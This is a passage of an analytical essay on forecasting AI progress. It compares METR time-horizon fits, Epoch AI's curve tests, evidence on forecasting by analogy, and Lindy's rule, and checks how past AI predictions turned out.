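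Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids can look nearly exponential until the last one bends. The percentage growth rate in this simplified version falls each time a factor flattens, so it cannot produce the faster growth that METR measured after 2023. The version they fitted to the data can produce it, because reasoning multiplies base capability by 1 plus a term that starts near zero. But that version fitted the horizons less well than the single sigmoid did, and its typical error was 14 minutes.

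A version of the paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

Later measurements were far above the single sigmoid. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. Since o3 was released seven weeks before the fitted inflection point and had a horizon of 110 minutes, the fit implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Two weeks before the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 systems, but the confidence interval of about 2 to 20 hours included the implied ceiling. METR later estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours,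 so even the low end was above the implied ceiling.

Part of the gap may come from METR's move to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. But when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 systems with the new set, most results stayed within their original margins of error.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this fit first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early. Scott Alexander's criticism of the fitted curve is correct, though it overlooks the disclaimers published with the curve. He asks anyone who predicts a plateau to explain what would cause it. The product model partly provides that explanation, but Ge and colleagues infer the limits of reasoning training from the horizons themselves and have no separate measurement of how much more it can add.

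METR's original exponential also predicted time horizons that were too low. Starting from o3's 110 minutes and doubling every 207 days gives about 5 hours in February 2026 and about 10 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out with a horizon of about a work week.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A fairer way to choose between curves is to fit them to early results and see how well they predict later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) did this with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the first few results, judged them mainly by how well they predicted results up to six months ahead, then added the next result and repeated the process.

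The eight curves included a straight line, a line that could bend once, and a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The other five got steeper over time, and the most extreme was a hyperbola with a singularity. On these scales, a straight line already means exponential growth in METR's horizon.

Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted them best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several other curves did almost as well, and leaving out a single result or a short stretch of data could change which curve did best. Epoch AI therefore can't say exactly how fast AI is now progressing, or whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

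The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came at about the same time. Developers did more reinforcement learning (the method behind reasoning training) and let models use more computing power on each task. The data can't separate the effects of these changes.

Progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate, and a single straight line predicted it best. WeirdML allows only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in speed would be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated rely mainly on mathematics and programming. These subjects suit reasoning training because a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

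None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling, so the study is much better evidence against steady progress than against a future plateau. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does include a curve that levels off, and finds that four shapes fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts. If the horizon grows exponentially, it reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. If it grows faster than exponentially, it reaches that point between mid-2028 and early 2032, and if it levels off at a low enough ceiling, it never does.

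### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that going from tasks that take humans 3 minutes to ones that take 30 is as big a step for an AI as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much easier step than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their model was also better than METR's at predicting results that weren't used to fit it.

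They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their finding may strengthen the case for acceleration. The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and o1 (40 minutes), with most of that increase in the easy range. It then grew 18-fold in the 14 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, although those doublings should have been harder.

The acceleration could still be partly an artefact of the tasks. If long tasks separate weak systems from strong ones more sharply than short tasks, constant progress will appear to speed up when systems move on to the long ones. The ECI could have a similar bias, because many of the tests added since 2024 involve mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, where newer models are strongest.

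Each result depends on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading systems of late 2025, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a system's horizon. A developer could gain these successes by training on similar problems. The article also finds that a system's simple percentage of correct answers is enough to reproduce the exponential trend, as expected from the link between the two scales.

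The 80 per cent horizons are more controversial than the 50 per cent ones. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* claims that METR's figures are wrong by about a factor of ten. After reviewing its own modelling choices, METR (2026) suggests that the figures should perhaps be about 20 per cent higher, but can't rule out a correction of anywhere between 0 and 50 per cent. These disputes affect estimates of when AI will be reliable enough for a given job much more than the shape of the curve.

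### Measurements in late 2026

By spring 2026 the best systems could do so many of METR's tasks that few remained to show where they would fail. A set of tasks that is too easy can hide either a slowdown or an acceleration. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) had already noted that the leap to Claude Opus 4.6 might be real or a statistical accident.

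In November, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title also includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, horizons are still doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

In January 2026 METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and its revised figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending the trend from that figure to September gives about 48 hours, which is close to the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra, though this is only a rough test. *METR Time Horizons* also put growth at about tenfold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. There is no clear sign of a slowdown yet, but the forecast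 covers another year.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, and AI systems did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the systems designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of these tasks doesn't show how fast this kind of ability is improving, so its curve could be lower than the one for software but parallel to it, or much flatter.

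Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the curve is flatter, using data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff gave to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. These tasks are real work, so they are better evidence of AI's usefulness than tests that a computer can mark. But staff may also give harder work to better systems, in which case the success rate would rise more slowly than ability. The OpenAI record is also short, covering five months at one company.

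From data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score was rising by about 15 points a year. A straight line from o1 at that rate reaches 168 or 169 in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Growth in the index therefore sped up once, around the arrival of reasoning models, and has not accelerated since. This matches Epoch AI's two separate lines, whereas curves that keep getting steeper would generally have predicted a higher score.

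AI may be contributing to its own improvement even if the index is steady. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study, also from November, according to which AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If research is getting harder at the same time, part of that help would only offset the added difficulty and keep the line straight. The index also lags, because developers start work on a system months before anyone can test it.

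## How well forecasts from analogy perform

Most long-range forecasts about AI can't be checked yet, but researchers have tested forecasts by analogy in other areas. These were usually more accurate than unaided guesses. Their errors were still large, even though the cases being compared were much more alike than AI and electricity are.

### Predicting the outcome of conflicts

People who reason by analogy often stop at the first comparison they think of. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a more careful procedure. An expert lists similar past cases, rates how similar each is, and notes which of the possible outcomes each points to. Someone else then turns the answers into a forecast, for example by taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

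A test of structured analogies used eight real conflicts, including a sit-in by artists who wanted more money from their government and a dispute between two countries over river water. Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance. With structured analogies, 46 per cent of forecasts were right. When experts could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, 60 per cent of their forecasts were right.

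That last figure may exaggerate the value of experience, because nobody assigned experts to the group at random. Those who thought of several analogies may have been better forecasters anyway, or had easier conflicts to predict. In Kesten Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy. The most accurate method in the thesis was role-playing, in which people acted out the parties' roles. It was right 62 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for structured analogies. Role-playing imitates the process that produces the outcome, so it resembles a causal model more than an analogy.

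Experts who forecast without a method were no more accurate when they were confident. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were right in 28 per cent of 68 high-confidence forecasts and 41 per cent of 35 low-confidence ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

Later evidence on analogies is weaker. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes in an EU country, one that subsidised laptops for students and one that taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts who first recalled similar schemes were only 8.4 per cent more accurate than twenty who used no method, although those who recalled two or three schemes did better. Five people who met and pooled their analogies improved accuracy by 54.4 per cent.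 Collaboration had not helped in Green and Armstrong's experiment, and one group of five is too little evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Forecasting the sales of new products

Forecasting a conflict means choosing among a few possible outcomes, but forecasts about AI usually concern the shape of a curve. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested analogies on curves in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They used 23 older products, such as camcorders and cordless telephones, to forecast the yearly sales of 21 products launched in the United States after 1995, such as digital cameras and smartphones.

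They used the Bass model, and for each forecast they took its coefficients of innovation (p) and imitation (q) from one or more of the older products. The table shows how far off the forecasts were in a typical year, as a percentage of the new product's average yearly sales.

| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales | 13.7% |
| The best older product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% |
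| The most similar older product | 64.9% |
| One older product chosen at random | 69.3% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| Average of all 23 | 53.3% |
| Two published averages for consumer electronics | 69.0% and 103.1% |

The researchers judged similarity by thirteen features, including whether a product was portable and how many days an average earner had to work to buy it. The most similar product did not predict sales statistically significantly better than a random one. Averaging across several products improved the forecasts, probably because the products' peculiarities partly cancelled out. Almost all of the improvement came from the first five or six products, and how the researchers chose them made little difference.

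Forecasting from the best older product would have halved the error, so a good analogy often existed, but nobody could identify it in advance. Choosing a product from the same category was not enough. Goodwin and colleagues examined 54 products in five groups, from farm equipment to medical equipment, and found no significant difference in p or q between the groups.

Imitation also became stronger after 1995, perhaps because the internet spread news of products faster or because prices fell faster. One set of forecasts put q, the imitation coefficient, too low by 0.26 on average. If p is 0.02, raising q from 0.4 to 0.66 moves the peak of adoption from about seven years after launch to about five. A forecaster in 1995 could not have found this change in the sales of older products.

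Goodwin and colleagues made the test easier by using the eventual market size, which they estimated from the later sales, in every forecast and by leaving out older products whose sales did not fit the Bass model.

AI forecasters have much less evidence to draw on. They don't know the ceiling on AI progress, and they have no completed case of a machine that designs its own successors. The things they usually compare AI to, such as hybrid corn, ape brains and chain reactions, differ from one another far more than a camcorder differs from a digital camera. No forecaster has direct experience of human evolution, either. Errors of 50 per cent are therefore probably a best case for forecasts about AI based on analogy.

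### Competing reference classes

Before forecasters can average over similar cases, they have to decide which cases count as similar. For AI, that choice largely determines the answer:

| Reference class | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers | Decades of reorganisation, then perhaps an extra percentage point of growth a year |
| New growth modes, such as farming and industry | World output doubling every week to every month |
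| New kinds of mind, such as the first humans | One newcomer far outstripping everything before it, with no particular growth rate |
| Trends in computing, such as Moore's law | The same steady doubling, even after machines surpass people |
| Prophecies of a new world | Nothing much, because no such prophecy has come true |

If world growth rose from 3 to 4 per cent a year, output would double in about 18 years, which is more than 200 times longer than a doubling time of one month. Averaging doesn't help here as it did with electronics, because neither reference class supports the midpoint, which is about fifteen months on a logarithmic scale.

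The growth-mode forecast comes from a 2008 blog post by Robin Hanson, who counted four earlier transitions: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He expected the next one to take a few years at most. Yudkowsky objects that four cases can't justify a forecast as specific as a doubling time. He also thinks forecasters are stretching an analogy too far when each finds a different reference class obvious. His objection also applies to his own comparisons of AI to the arrival of human intelligence and of self-replicating life.

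People who choose a reference class often say they are taking the "outside view", a phrase that covers several different practices. In a 2021 post, Daniel Kokotajlo listed many of them, including counting how often similar events happened, extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to expert surveys, and marking down any prediction that sounds strange. Psychologists have good evidence for some of these practices in some settings, but that evidence doesn't apply to the others. Kokotajlo recommended naming the specific method instead. Hanson's argument from growth modes, for example, uses a reference class of four, whereas Ray Kurzweil extends a trend.

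### Hanson's outside view and the Lucas critique

The term comes from psychology, where there is strong evidence for the method. The date people finished their Christmas shopping last year is a good guide to when they will finish this year. Asking them to picture this year's shopping in detail makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate. People who run a project make the same mistake, and outsiders who have seen similar projects often predict its length better.

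Hanson applied this lesson to AI, arguing that errors build up quickly in detailed reasoning about unfamiliar events and that people always find some reason to call the present case an exception. New theories are easy to invent, so he wanted forecasters to test them on familiar cases before applying them to distant ones.

Yudkowsky's reply draws on the economist Robert Lucas. For years, economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high, a relationship called the Phillips curve. They observed it while the Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation. When the Fed began to tolerate more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. In 1976 Lucas concluded that a past pattern can fail when a policy changes its causes, and that forecasters should instead model what stays the same, such as people's preferences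 and the available technology.

Yudkowsky thinks the same applies to Moore's law, because it records how fast human engineers improved chips. He asked Kurzweil why Kurzweil's chart kept the same doubling time even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the difficulty of improving chips might rise at the same rate as their designers' intelligence. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. A mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do eighteen months of thinking in 47 seconds, and he doubted it would still need eighteen months to design the next chip.

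Hanson's model left out faster and better-designed minds. He told Yudkowsky that omitting an effect from a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted that every model omits something, but argued that Hanson's omissions all push the forecast towards growth that is too slow.

The Lucas critique is a good reason to distrust an old growth rate once AI does most of the research, but it doesn't supply a new one. It also counts against extrapolations of rapid AI progress, because the recent trend depends on investment that could stop growing. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and claimed only that growth would speed up, not by how much. Economists who followed Lucas's advice have had the same trouble. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that a leading model built on that advice forecast American growth and inflation very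 poorly, as did its rivals.

Yudkowsky argues that the outside view works less well when a new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. The electronics study supports him on this point, because a change in buyers' behavior made forecasts inaccurate even within a single industry. But this doesn't show that a causal model of AI would forecast better, since nobody has tested one on a completed case.

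### Lindy's rule

A forecaster who trusts neither a reference class nor a causal model can still use Lindy's rule, which requires only a trend's age. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies it to a seven-year-old AI trend.

The trend has lasted seven years so far. If it ends within the next two, today falls in the last two ninths of its life. A randomly chosen moment has a two-in-nine chance of being in that part, so the trend has a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years and a 78 per cent chance of lasting longer. By the same reasoning, it has an even chance of lasting another seven years.

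Alexander uses the example of two geysers. If one last erupted ten minutes ago, the rule gives an 86 per cent chance that it will erupt within the next hour. If the other last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

The calculation assumes that you have arrived at a random moment and know nothing about how long such things usually last. Lifetimes then follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are so long that the average is infinite. Alexander's "on average" must therefore mean the median, and he admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

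The physicist Richard Gott published the same rule in 1993. He had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and the rule gave it an even chance of standing for between 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. Another physicist, Carlton Caves, objected in 2000 that we nearly always know something about how long things last. For example, the rule gives a twelve-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24. Caves picked six dogs over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age, but Gott declined.

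Alexander proposes the rule only for what forecasters don't understand. But forecasters usually ask about a trend once it has become famous, which may be early or late in its life, rather than at a random moment.

The age of the trend is also debatable. Alexander says that dramatic improvement goes back at least to GPT-1, which he dates to 2017. Counting from that year lowers the chance that the trend will end within two years to 18 per cent, while counting only from the arrival of reasoning models raises it to 50 per cent.

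The rule also doesn't predict how a trend will end. Alexander applies it to any change of shape, so his 22 per cent includes the chance that progress speeds up. The chance of a plateau within two years must then be lower than 22 per cent, but the rule gives no way to calculate how much lower.

### How dated forecasts about AI have turned out

Some forecasts about AI can now be checked. Few of them rest on analogy alone, so their accuracy mostly reflects how well people judge and extend trends. Both camps have made clear mistakes.

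*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast of rapid progress. In early 2026, the project graded its predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantitative measures had advanced at only about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI would solve 85 per cent of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best published score at that time was about 75 per cent.

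In the scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. The one-year delay is small compared with the decades that separate many forecasters' predictions. However, the scenario's most dramatic predictions are still untested, and the people who graded its accuracy also wrote it.

More cautious forecasters made larger errors about capability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. It later compared their forecasts with what AI had achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

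| What AI achieved | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21% | 9% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

A single mistaken view about the speed of progress would produce all four failures, so they are not independent. Forecasters recruited by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt made the same error in an earlier contest. In August 2021, they predicted that the best score on MATH would be about 13 per cent by the following June, but it was 50 per cent.

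Predictions that growth would plateau by a particular date have done no better. METR's measurements soon rose far above Ge and colleagues' sigmoid, just as oil and solar power grew past early forecasts of where they would level off.

In March 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, predicted that there would be no massive advance that year and that GPT-5 would either disappoint or not come out. GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025. But OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before answering, in September 2024, so whether Marcus was right depends on whether o1 counts as a "massive" advance.

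Enthusiasts' forecasts have been least accurate about how soon AI would change people's work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, American hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and might write essentially all of it within a year. Fourteen months later, Anthropic said that AI wrote over 80 per cent of the company's own approved code, and few companies use AI as heavily.

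Cautious forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, while enthusiasts overestimated how quickly organisations would change. Both errors are consistent with the gap between capability and adoption. The examples are too few and too famous to be a fair sample, but they are a reason not to infer the adoption curve from the capability curve, or the reverse.

### Tests for an analogy

Each of these tests guards against a failure described above:

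- Are there several comparable cases? The single most similar product predicted electronics sales no better than a random one.
- Does the likeness involve a cause, and does that cause still work in the same way? Portability and price did not identify the right product, and forecasts from older products missed the rise in imitation.
- Does the forecast survive a change of reference class? If the doubling time can be a month or 18 years depending on the list of precedents, the list is doing most of the work.
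- Has the forecaster used what people already know about timescales? Gott's rule fails for dogs because everyone knows roughly how long they live.
- Do the source and the forecast concern the same quantity? Hinton went from what software could do to how many radiologists hospitals would need.
- Could a named measurement prove the forecast wrong by a named date? "No massive advance" had a date but no measurement, so people can still argue about whether it came true.
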